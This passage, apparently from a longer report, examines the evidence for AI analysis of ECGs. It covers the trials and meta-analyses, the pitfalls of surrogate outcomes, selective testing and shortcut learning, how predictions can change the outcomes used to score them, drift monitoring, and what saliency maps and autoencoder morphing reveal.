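The true number of patients per death averted could be very different. A hazard ratio of 0.70, the favourable end of the confidence interval, would cut a 4.3% risk by about 1.3 percentage points, or one death averted per 78 patients. A ratio of 0.99, the other end, would avert one death per roughly 2,300 patients. A few more deaths in the intervention group would have made the result statistically insignificant.

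The Taiwanese result is still worth taking seriously, because the researchers chose death, a hard outcome, as the primary outcome in advance. The benefit also appeared among patients with high-risk ECGs, as expected if the alerts caused it, with a hazard ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) in a preplanned analysis. The Nigerian trial's excess of deaths was also statistically significant, but it was based on 15 deaths, compared with roughly 600 in the Taiwanese trial.

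One secondary result was that, among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% of the intervention group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group (hazard ratio 0.07, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.56). The hazard ratio implies a 93% reduction in cardiac deaths, which a warning message is very unlikely to achieve. The wide confidence interval implies that there were only one or two cardiac deaths in the intervention group. The alerts may have prevented some cardiac deaths, but this result is weak evidence of how many.

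#### How an alert might save a life

An EAGLE alert suggests a specific disease, which a scan can confirm and drugs can treat, but an alert that someone is likely to die doesn't identify what is wrong. In the Taiwanese trial, flagged patients received more intensive care when their physicians had the alerts, but the researchers acknowledge they cannot fully explain how this reduced mortality. In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Lin, one of the researchers, says patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most. Doctors would have given intensive care to visibly critical patients anyway, but the alerts prompted them to reassess patients who looked stable.

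This explanation is reasonable but unconfirmed, so it is hard to predict whether the alerts would work elsewhere. If they save lives by getting patients into intensive care sooner, a hospital with no free intensive care beds may see no benefit.

Scarce beds could also have distorted the trial's result. Both groups were in the same hospitals, so flagged patients may have taken beds or attention that control patients would otherwise have had. If some control patients died as a result, the difference between the groups would exaggerate the benefit. The trial could instead understate the benefit if physicians learned from the alerts to watch their control patients more closely. The published results do not show whether either effect occurred, or which was larger. A trial that assigned whole hospitals to one group or the other could largely avoid both problems.

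#### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody has yet repeated the trial independently. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, searched for randomised trials up to April 2026 and found no other trial with death as its primary outcome. Independent repetition matters all the more because several of the trial's researchers stand to profit from the system, as Hadida Barzilai and colleagues note.

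The closest thing to a second test is the Taiwanese trial of alerts about ejection fraction, which recorded deaths as a secondary outcome. Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% in the control group had died, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). Deaths did not differ among flagged patients either. This is mildly discouraging, but it does not contradict the mortality trial. The network was designed to detect weak hearts instead of risk of death, the follow-up was two months shorter, and the confidence interval only just excludes a benefit as large as the one in the mortality trial.

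### Adding up the trials

Ong and colleagues reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI in heart and stroke care. They rated 7 at low risk of bias, 15 as raising some concerns, and 9, including EAGLE, at high risk. A common problem was that clinicians knew which patients the AI was being used for. Trials of how clinicians respond to alerts cannot avoid this. It matters more when the outcome is a diagnosis, which depends on how hard clinicians look for it, than when the outcome is death.

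Twenty-two of the 31 trials reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome, but mostly on measures of process, such as how long an examination took or how many cases doctors detected. Some of these measures are close to what patients care about. In one Taiwanese trial, AI-ECG alerts cut the time from a heart attack patient's arrival to the reopening of the blocked artery by 14 minutes. In another, alerts about atrial fibrillation increased new diagnoses and prescriptions of drugs that prevent strokes. Only three of the 31 trials had a hard primary outcome, such as death, and of those only the mortality trial tested alerts from an ordinary ECG.

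Ong and colleagues combined EAGLE, TRICORDER, the Nigerian trial and the Taiwanese inpatient trial to estimate the effect of AI-ECG on the detection of heart failure. They found no significant effect (risk ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 2.14), but the interval is wide enough to be compatible with either a harmful effect or a doubling of diagnoses. The trials' results also differed far more than chance would explain, with about 90% of the variation reflecting real differences between the trials (I²).

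Removing TRICORDER eliminates the variation between the trials and raises the risk ratio to 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85), which is on the edge of statistical significance. The four trials probably should not be averaged together, because TRICORDER counted diagnoses among everyone registered with a practice, most of whom never had the AI examination, while EAGLE and the Taiwanese trial counted them among people whose ECGs the software had already analysed. The separate results are more informative than the average of 1.22, which describes neither way of using the technology. Alerts from software that ran automatically on routine ECGs increased diagnoses, but distributing a device that doctors had to remember to use did not.

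Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled the same trials except TRICORDER and reached a more favourable conclusion. They also obtained a risk ratio of 1.36, but with a narrower interval, from 1.12 to 1.64. They estimate that doctors would have to screen 204 patients to make one extra diagnosis. Ong and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for the uncertainty in estimating variation between settings from three trials, which explains at least part of the difference. With so few trials, their wider interval is safer to rely on.

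Ahmed and colleagues also had to allow for EAGLE's cluster design. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (average cluster size − 1) × intracluster correlation,

where the intracluster correlation measures how much patients in the same cluster resemble each other. With 45 clusters averaging 503 patients and a correlation of 0.0017, the divisor is 1.85, so EAGLE's 22,641 patients count as only about 12,200. However, EAGLE randomised 120 teams, and 45 was the number of clinics and hospitals they worked in. Using the teams gives a divisor of about 1.3 and an effective size of about 17,000. The mistake made the result look less certain than it was, and it barely affects the estimate.

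Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of their main result as high in the review's text but low in its table. The low rating reflects that the clinicians were not blinded and that the trials differed in their patients, tools and cut-offs, and it fits the evidence better. They acknowledge that the results do not show that patients lived longer or felt better, and that some of the extra diagnoses may have been unnecessary.

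Larger trials with hard outcomes are feasible. Ong and colleagues include a Chinese trial of 21,603 stroke patients, in which patients at hospitals with an AI decision-support system had 26% fewer new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths over three months. That system analyses brain scans, so the result is not evidence for AI-ECG, but a trial of similar size could repeat the Taiwanese mortality study in other hospitals. AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, two further trials of AI-ECG screening for a low ejection fraction, had not reported results when Ahmed and colleagues last searched in September 2026.

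## How outcome data can mislead

A large randomised trial that counts deaths leaves little doubt about what it measured. Most evidence on AI-ECG comes from other sources, such as archived scans, medical records and trials that count diagnoses. Such data can give a precise but wrong answer, and collecting more of the same data usually makes the answer more precise but no more accurate.

### Measuring the wrong outcome

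Heart attack survivors who have many extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly, so it was reasonable to hope that drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three such drugs. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered a first phase, in which doctors tried the drugs and checked with a portable monitor whether the extra beats subsided. Only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats had subsided on a drug entered the main comparison, in which they were randomly assigned to receive that drug or a placebo.

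The treatment had thus already succeeded at reducing extra heartbeats in every patient the trial compared. Yet after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped testing those two drugs.

Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. An abstract of the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs to arrhythmia, against 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped to prevent. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were equally common in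 both groups, so a trial that counted only those problems would have made the drugs look harmless. The researchers could not explain the additional deaths.

Extra heartbeats predict sudden death, but removing them does not necessarily prevent it. They may be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case a drug can remove the extra beats, leave the damage and do harm in some other way. The output of an AI-ECG could mislead doctors similarly. In Noseworthy's example, surgery sharply reduced the network's estimated probability that a woman had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Even if the output predicts deaths very well, only a trial that counts deaths can show that treatments which lower it also save lives. Researchers may be tempted to test new treatments by the output alone, since it takes ten seconds to measure.

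The surrogate outcome in CAST concealed harm, but surrogate outcomes more often exaggerate a benefit. *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke* (Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021) reports the LOOP study of 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 who had risk factors for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation. The researchers randomly assigned 1,501 of them to an implanted heart monitor and the rest to usual care. If the monitor recorded an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting at least six minutes, the researchers recommended blood thinners. They followed half of the participants for more than five years.

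| | Implanted monitor | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% | 3.17 (2.81 to 3.59) |
| Started blood thinners | 29.7% | 13.1% | 2.72 (2.41 to 3.08) |
| Stroke or a clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% | 0.80 (0.61 to 1.05) |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% | 1.26 (0.95 to 1.69) |

The monitors roughly tripled diagnoses and treatment of atrial fibrillation, but the fall in strokes was not statistically significant. Svendsen and colleagues suggest that not all atrial fibrillation is worth screening for. A brief episode that only a permanent monitor would catch may be much less dangerous than the atrial fibrillation that brings people to a doctor.

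LOOP does not rule out a benefit from screening. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 35% reduction in strokes, and the confidence interval is compatible with a reduction of 39%. If the observed difference is real, then for every 100 people with a monitor there were about 20 additional diagnoses, one fewer stroke and nearly one more major bleed. Counting each additional diagnosis as a prevented stroke would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of about 18. BEAGLE, the Mayo study of AI-guided monitoring, counted episodes as short as 30 seconds, so the value of its additional diagnoses is even less certain.

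#### When cost stands in for illness

A stand-in can also work well on average but fail for a particular group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex health needs and give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, because sick people generally cost more to treat and insurers keep good records of what they pay.

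The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The researchers point to practical barriers to care, distrust and discrimination. Because less money was spent on Black patients, an accurate forecast of spending made them look healthier than they were. Closing the health gap between Black and white patients with the same score would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

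Validating the scores against costs could not have revealed this, however many patients were included. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a second outcome, the illnesses in patients' health records. These records may have understated how ill Black patients were, because diagnoses also depend on access to care, but blood pressure readings and laboratory results supported the same finding.

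The remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted. The researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions, using the same patients and method. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model, which was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million people, where Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead reduced that excess by 84%.

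When researchers can measure only a stand-in for the outcome they care about, they can at least check the predictions against another outcome with different flaws, as Obermeyer's team did.

### Testing only some of the patients

Only about half of the people EchoNext flagged in its silent deployment had a scan. A simplified example shows how little such data can establish. Suppose that a network flags 1,000 people, that doctors test 500 of them, and that 375 of those tested (75%) are ill. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 are ill, so the network could have been right about anywhere from 375 of the 1,000 (37.5%), if none of them are, to 875 (87.5%), if all of them are.

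In general, if doctors test a share *t* of the flagged people and a share *p* of those tested are ill, the true positive predictive value lies between

*t* × *p* and *t* × *p* + (1 − *t*).

The gap between these bounds is 1 − *t*, the share of flagged people whom nobody tested. It is 50 percentage points for a thousand flagged people and would still be 50 for a million. An ordinary confidence interval around the 75% would be narrow and would not reflect this uncertainty, because it covers only chance variation among the people tested.

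The problem is worse for missed cases. Suppose the network left another 9,000 people unflagged and nobody tested any of them. If all of them were healthy, the network's sensitivity would be 100%. If all of them were ill, it could be as low as 4% (375 / 9,375). Both extremes are absurd, but we know that from general knowledge about how common the disease is, not from the study.

Researchers can narrow the bounds by making assumptions. Doctors usually test the people who seem most likely to be ill, so illness is probably no more common among untested people than among tested ones. If so, the upper bound falls from 87.5% to 75%. The assumption is plausible but not certain, since doctors may also skip the test for patients who are too frail for treatment.

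*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds, instead of a single answer, for the general case in which the people who decide whom to test know things that the data omit. A single answer requires the further assumptions that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested and that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those tested are no more likely to be ill than the others. The second assumption is hard to defend in a hospital, because a doctor may order a scan after noticing that a patient looks grey and struggles to finish a sentence, and the data may include neither observation.

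A better solution is to test a random sample of the remaining people, which can be fairly small. Suppose the researchers scan 100 of the 500 untested people at random and find that 40 are ill. That suggests about 200 of the 500 are ill, so the network was right about roughly 575 of the 1,000 people. Allowing for chance, its true accuracy probably lies between 53% and 62%. The random sample has narrowed the range of possible accuracy from 50 percentage points to about 9, which adding 100,000 more patients chosen by doctors could not have done.

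#### A ranking that reverses

Selective testing can also make the network itself worse. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes how this happens when an ECG shows only some forms of a disease. Suppose 1,000 people have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. Many doctors will order a test because of an abnormal ECG alone, but will test someone with a normal ECG only if something else is alarming, such as severe chest pain.

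| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Tested | 60 | 500 |
| Ill among the tested | 45 (75%) | 150 (30%) |
| Ill among the untested | 5 of 940 (0.5%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

In these invented figures, people with an abnormal ECG are four times as likely to be ill as people with a normal one. A network trained on the tested people would learn the opposite, because the few people tested despite a normal ECG had such worrying symptoms. It would also score well on any test set drawn from tested people. But a hospital would want to use it on untested people, and it would rank those at lowest risk as being at highest risk.

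Schubert and colleagues looked for this pattern in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. Doctors confirm it by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, so only patients they already suspect of having it get a definite answer. The researchers trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had been catheterised, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models' AUC was between 0.74 and 0.77. The researchers then tested how well the models predicted major cardiovascular events within 30 days in patients who had had neither a catheter nor a stress test. The AUC fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

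Both the patients and the outcome had changed, and the change in outcome may explain some of the fall. Surgeons may be reluctant to operate on very frail people, so a model that predicts who receives a stent or bypass could rank frail people low even though they suffer many cardiovascular events. A second experiment partly addresses this. The researchers trained separate models on Chinese patients, all of whom had undergone catheterisation, and evaluated them on the same untested emergency patients with the same outcome. A model trained to detect completely blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.71. A model for unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. Among the tenth of patients it scored highest, 5.7% had an event, compared with 34.3% of the tenth it scored lowest.

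The choice of target clearly mattered, but selective testing may not have been the whole reason. A model that learns to tell unstable angina from heart attacks will associate a normal ECG with angina regardless of how doctors chose the patients. Heart attacks without the classic ECG sign can also leave the tracing normal, yet the model trained on them still reached 0.68, which does not fit the theory well. The researchers' simulation is cleaner evidence for the mechanism, because the ranking reversed only when testing was selective and the model also could not detect some of the disease.

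Reweighting the tested patients to resemble everyone else is a common statistical correction. In the simulation, it failed when the weights depended only on the ECG and worked when they included everything that had influenced the decision to test. Analysts of real records rarely know all of those influences. Schubert and colleagues therefore recommend training on forms of disease that the ECG can show, and testing the result on people outside the usual testing pathway. The networks for low ejection fraction still ranked people well in the Russian and Korean studies, where no doctor had chosen whom to scan.

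Results also depend on which patients without the condition are included for comparison. Lin and colleagues warn that results from contests between AI and doctors may not apply to ordinary practice, because the organisers include unusually many ill patients. In one contest to identify a particular type of heart attack, nearly half of the patients without that type were having another type. This made the task harder than it would be among ordinary patients with chest pain, whereas using healthy volunteers for comparison would have made it easier.

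### Shortcuts and wrong labels

A network can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) documented a clear case in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,602 hip X-rays. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. But similar models could identify from the image which scanner had taken it (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Such details help predict fractures because hospitals handle patients differently when they suspect one. Information about the patient's path through the hospital predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89.

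To find out what information the fracture model was using, the researchers changed the comparison group. They selected patients without a fracture who resembled those with one, first in a few respects and then in many. If the model was detecting fractures, this should have made little difference to its performance.

| Patients without a fracture | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
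| Matched for all recorded patient traits, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched for patient traits and hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The researchers then ran the same kind of test on another team's fracture model, though with fewer variables to match, and that model's AUC stayed at 0.99. So a model can pass this test, and X-rays evidently contain enough information to find fractures.

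How a model reaches a correct prediction matters. A doctor already knows, for example, that her patient is 85 and has just fallen. If the model's score mostly reflects the same facts, she counts them twice when she adds the score to her own judgment. The score may also become useless when the hospital replaces its scanner, if the model relies on features specific to that scanner.

Researchers can also test for a shortcut by altering the input. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes an experiment with chest X-rays, which carry a small marker to distinguish left from right. The marker's style differed between the collections of images with and without Covid. When the researchers swapped the markers, the predicted odds of Covid rose for images given the marker common among Covid patients and fell for images given the other marker. Swapping random patches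 of the same size had much less effect, so the marker influenced the prediction.

That experiment was possible because somebody could see the marker and suspect it. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans have used patients' sex and race as shortcuts even where people cannot see the cues. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) names differences in image resolution as another possible shortcut. An ECG network could also be using a shortcut, since nobody can see what it detects and networks can estimate a person's age from an ECG. Heart disease becomes more common with age, so a network that detected only age would still do better than guessing.

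Testing the network at another hospital would not reveal this shortcut, because old people are at higher risk there too. A better test is to compare the network with a simple formula based on age and sex, or to calculate the AUC separately for people of nearly the same age. If a network has an AUC of 0.85 among all adults but 0.55 among people aged 70 to 74, it is mostly estimating age. Calculating the AUC separately for each ECG machine or hospital department can likewise show whether the network relies on those differences, provided someone has recorded them.

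Errors in the labels are harder to find, because the test set usually contains the same errors as the training set. Suppose a hospital's doctors overlook half of all heart failure in women. A network trained on their diagnoses will estimate women's risk at half its true level, yet it will look well calibrated when researchers test it against further diagnoses from the same doctors. A network that recognised the overlooked cases would score worse, because each one would count as a false alarm. Obermeyer's team suspected a similar effect in Sweden, where hospitals probably under-record dangerous heart rhythms. Researchers can detect such errors by measuring every patient in a sample with the same instrument, whatever their records say.

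### Predictions that change the outcome

The outcomes discussed so far would have been the same without the network. But when doctors act on a forecast, they may change the event that researchers later use to score it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can then harm patients while its measured accuracy stays the same or improves.

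Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone, but the treatment has side effects and experts advise using it less. The hospital therefore builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital ends up treating only the patients who don't benefit.

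As an invented example, suppose that 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours all receive radiotherapy, and that 70 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. The model's AUC is about 0.65. If the hospital then withdraws radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, only 20 of them survive. Survival in the two groups now differs more, in the direction the model predicted, so the AUC rises to about 0.75. Twenty more patients have died within six months, but a hospital that monitors the AUC would conclude that its model is working better.

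In this case checking the model's calibration would reveal a problem, because it predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But people usually respond to poor calibration by updating the model with recent data. The updated model would correctly predict 20% survival, and the decision to withhold treatment would look even better justified.

Doctors do use forecasts in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Even if the technology later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.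 *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a forecast can block learning even when it does not change the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from someone who would have died anyway, the forecast did not cause the death, but nobody can tell this case from one in which it did.

#### Alerts that make a network look worse

When treatment works and doctors give it to the people at highest risk, the opposite error occurs, and an accurate model looks inaccurate. Suppose a network correctly predicts that 100 of every 1,000 flagged patients will die without extra care. Doctors respond to its alerts, and 69 die. The Taiwanese mortality trial found roughly this effect among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69). Because the predicted death rate was 10% and the observed rate was 6.9%, the network seems to overestimate the risk by 45%. Its AUC probably falls too, since treatment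 has brought the death rate of the patients it ranked highest closer to everyone else's.

An engineer who tried to correct the network would scale its predictions down. Some patients would then fall below the alert threshold, lose the extra care and return to their original risk. The hospital might even switch the network off for inaccuracy, although it was saving 31 lives per 1,000 flagged patients.

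van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting, where patients fall into two groups and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Before the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treated nobody | Benefit | Harm |
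| Patients at high risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treated nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The same change can therefore be a good or a bad sign. Real hospitals rarely fit these assumptions, and the researchers offer the table only for judging models already deployed without a proper evaluation.

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, and nothing else has changed, then using it made no difference to the outcome it predicts. Good calibration at both times means that patients with a given prediction had the same risk at both times, so either doctors treated them as before or the new treatment had no effect. Yet the researchers note that guidance from the FDA and its European counterpart on monitoring medical AI concentrates on whether predictive performance holds up.

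The problem applies mainly to forecasts. An alert about a weak heart cannot change the ejection fraction that an ultrasound measures the next day, so hospitals can still score the network that sends such alerts against ultrasound results. For a network that predicts death, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial. The control group shows what happens to patients without the alerts, which is what the network was trained to predict.

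### Performance that changes over time

Even if a network's weights stay fixed, the right answer for a given ECG may change. A hospital may buy machines that filter the signal differently, begin to serve younger patients, or adopt a treatment that makes an old danger sign less dangerous. A validation study measures the network's accuracy at the time researchers collected the data, which may be long before a hospital uses the network.

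Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss end-of-life care. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. A routine check uncovered the problem, but Parikh said many institutions do not routinely monitor their algorithms. Monitoring takes time and staff; at Stanford, an audit of two models took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

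The share of ECGs that a network flags is the easiest thing to monitor. If it doubles in the week when new machines arrive, somebody should investigate. But the share can also rise because patients are sicker, and it can stay constant while the network flags the wrong people.

Fresh reference tests are more reliable. A hospital could scan 100 randomly chosen flagged patients every few months and count how many have the disease. If the true share were 30%, the estimate would usually fall within 9 percentage points of it, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. Missed cases are far more expensive to monitor. In the hypothetical screening programme with 10,000 people, only about 1 in 300 unflagged people had a weak heart, so the hospital would have to scan about 3,000 of them to find ten.

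No scan can check a forecast of death, and recorded deaths are ambiguous once doctors respond to alerts. A control group resolves the ambiguity. The network also calculates the control patients' risk, but nobody sees the results or receives an alert. Suppose again that the network predicts 100 deaths per 1,000 flagged patients.

| Deaths per 1,000 with alerts | Deaths per 1,000 without alerts | Likely explanation |
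| --- | --- | --- |
| 69 | 100 | The predictions are right and the alerts save lives |
| 69 | 69 | The network now overestimates the risk and the alerts do nothing |
| 100 | 100 | The predictions are right and the alerts do nothing |
| 100 | 145 | The network now underestimates the risk, but the alerts save lives |

A hospital that gave alerts to everyone would see only the first column. It could not tell a network that saves lives from one that has drifted and does nothing. In the last case, it would see perfect calibration and miss the drift.

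The control group must be large enough to be informative. With 1,000 flagged patients and a true death rate of 10%, the observed rate would usually fall within 2 percentage points of the truth, so the hospital could distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 6.9%. With 200 patients, the margin would be about 4 points and it could not. But a large control group is hard to justify, because if the alerts prevent 31 deaths per 1,000 flagged patients, withholding them from 1,000 people to monitor the network would result in about 31 additional deaths.

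The objection is weaker while nobody knows whether alerts help, as is still true of most AI-ECG tools. A health system that cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once can also choose at random which hospitals receive it first and use the others as a temporary control group. Once every hospital has the tool, the system has to rely on comparisons with earlier years. As van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, these cannot separate the model's effect from anything else that changed over the same period.

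## What explanations and clinicians' review add

Testing a network against outcomes is slow and expensive, and hospitals have to repeat it as their patients and treatments change. Checking a network would be much easier if software could explain why it flagged a patient, or if a doctor could catch the network's mistakes by reviewing each output. Researchers often recommend such safeguards. Of the 140 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 24 proposed explanations, while only 6 proposed continued monitoring of systems in use. But an explanation that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless to a doctor deciding whether a particular alert is right.

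### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image or ECG that most influenced a network's output. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the output would change if one of the 60,000 numbers in the ECG were slightly different. If f is the network's output and xᵢ is one of those numbers,

saliency of xᵢ = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|.

The software does this for every number and colours the points with the largest values. Training uses the same kind of calculation to work out how to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the calculation concerns the input.

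A popular variant, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the network's inner layers, which turn the ECG into a set of simpler traces. Each trace is high wherever a particular learned pattern occurs. The software weights each trace by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on it, then adds the traces up. The total is highest at the moments in the recording that contributed most to the output.

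*Sudden cardiac arrest prediction via deep learning electrocardiogram analysis* (Oberdier, Neri and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a network that predicts cardiac arrest. The network relied mostly on the QRS complex, the tall spike that appears when the heart's lower chambers activate. This narrows down which features the network might be using, but a QRS complex can be too wide, too small or notched, and highlighting it does not show which of these mattered.

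Two networks can follow different rules and still produce identical maps. For example, one might flag a patient if the sum of two points in the ECG is high, and the other if the difference between them is large. In both, a small change to either point can shift the output by the same amount, and the maps show only the size of that shift. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin compares two maps of the same photograph, one showing the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contains a flute. They look almost the same. Rudin complains that researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which makes the method seem more informative than it is.

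Saliency maps are more useful when the highlighted location alone reveals a problem. Rudin mentions a network that had learned to pick up the word "portable", which indicates the type of machine, on chest X-rays. Anyone who saw that word highlighted would know something was wrong. But a shortcut in an ECG may have no particular location. If a network estimates a patient's age from small variations throughout the heartbeat, the map will highlight the heartbeat, as it might for a network that had found a disease.

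### Morphing a low-risk ECG into a high-risk one

Obermeyer's team built a second network to draw what their sudden-death network had found. According to Code & Cure, the second network was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress a heartbeat into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the heartbeat from the list. A small change to the list produces a slightly different heartbeat that still looks realistic.

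The autoencoder first converts a real ECG from a low-risk patient into its list of numbers. The software shifts these numbers slightly in a direction that raises the predicted risk, rebuilds the heartbeat and passes it to the original network for a new score. It repeats this until the original network rates the ECG as high-risk. The researchers can then watch the heartbeat change from one step to the next, which a saliency map cannot show.

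The autoencoder is needed because neural networks are easy to fool. If the researchers had altered the 60,000 numbers directly, they might have found only faint, medically meaningless noise that raised the score, like the changes Han's team used to fool an atrial fibrillation detector. Restricting the changes to realistic heartbeats makes this less likely. But morphing cannot show anything the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and autoencoders of this kind tend to smooth out fine detail.

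Cardiologists already knew many of the changes, including axis deviation, a shift in the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity. This is reassuring because nobody had programmed either network to detect those signs. One change that was new to the medical literature appeared in lead aVL, which views the heart from the upper left. The line's descent from the peak of the QRS complex was slurred instead of sharp.

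A referee asked whether repeating the experiment would produce different features. The researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had run it several times and that the changes in aVL were consistently the most striking, though they had judged this by eye.

#### Testing the slurring without the network

Once researchers can see a feature, they can test it against recorded deaths like any other predictor. The team measured the slurring by how steeply the line changes from one sample to the next (the first difference) and how abruptly that steepness changes (the second difference). At the referee's request, they also trained new networks on one lead at a time. The results come from the earlier version of the study.

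| Predictor of sudden death within a year | AUC | Sudden deaths among the riskiest 1.8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Network trained on aVL alone | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Original network, all twelve leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The average risk was 0.52%, so the patients who ranked highest on either measure died suddenly about three times as often as average. The feature therefore predicts risk by itself, though only weakly. A network given only lead aVL predicted risk far better than either measure of slurring, so even that one lead contains a lot of information that the two measures omit.

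The same measures of slurring worked about as well in most other leads as in aVL, and in lead III their AUCs were slightly higher, at 0.61 and 0.63. The researchers wrote that this challenged their earlier belief, and they now suspect a process spread throughout the heart muscle. They had noticed the change in aVL because it was easy for people to see there, but it was not much more important for the prediction in aVL than in other leads.

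Another referee suspected that the slurring might largely repeat what cardiologists already know from axis deviation. The researchers put both into a regression, along with heart rate and other standard ECG measurements. A difference of one standard deviation in the first measure of slurring in aVL was associated with a difference of about 0.10 percentage points in the yearly risk of sudden death, compared with 0.08 points for the axis. The first measure therefore adds information beyond the axis. The second measure of slurring in aVL had no statistically significant association with sudden death. The researchers list only ECG measurements as controls, so the slurring may partly reflect age or other illnesses.

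Scarring in the heart is also a possible physical cause. Some of the high-risk patients had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, and Scientific American reports that these showed subtle, diffuse scarring. Scar tissue can interfere with the electrical signal as it passes through the heart, which would fit the slurred waveform. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary because no biopsies have confirmed it. Doctors also don't choose patients for a heart MRI at random, so scarring may be common among scanned patients whatever their ECGs look like. The link would be more convincing if scanned patients with low-risk ECGs had less scarring.

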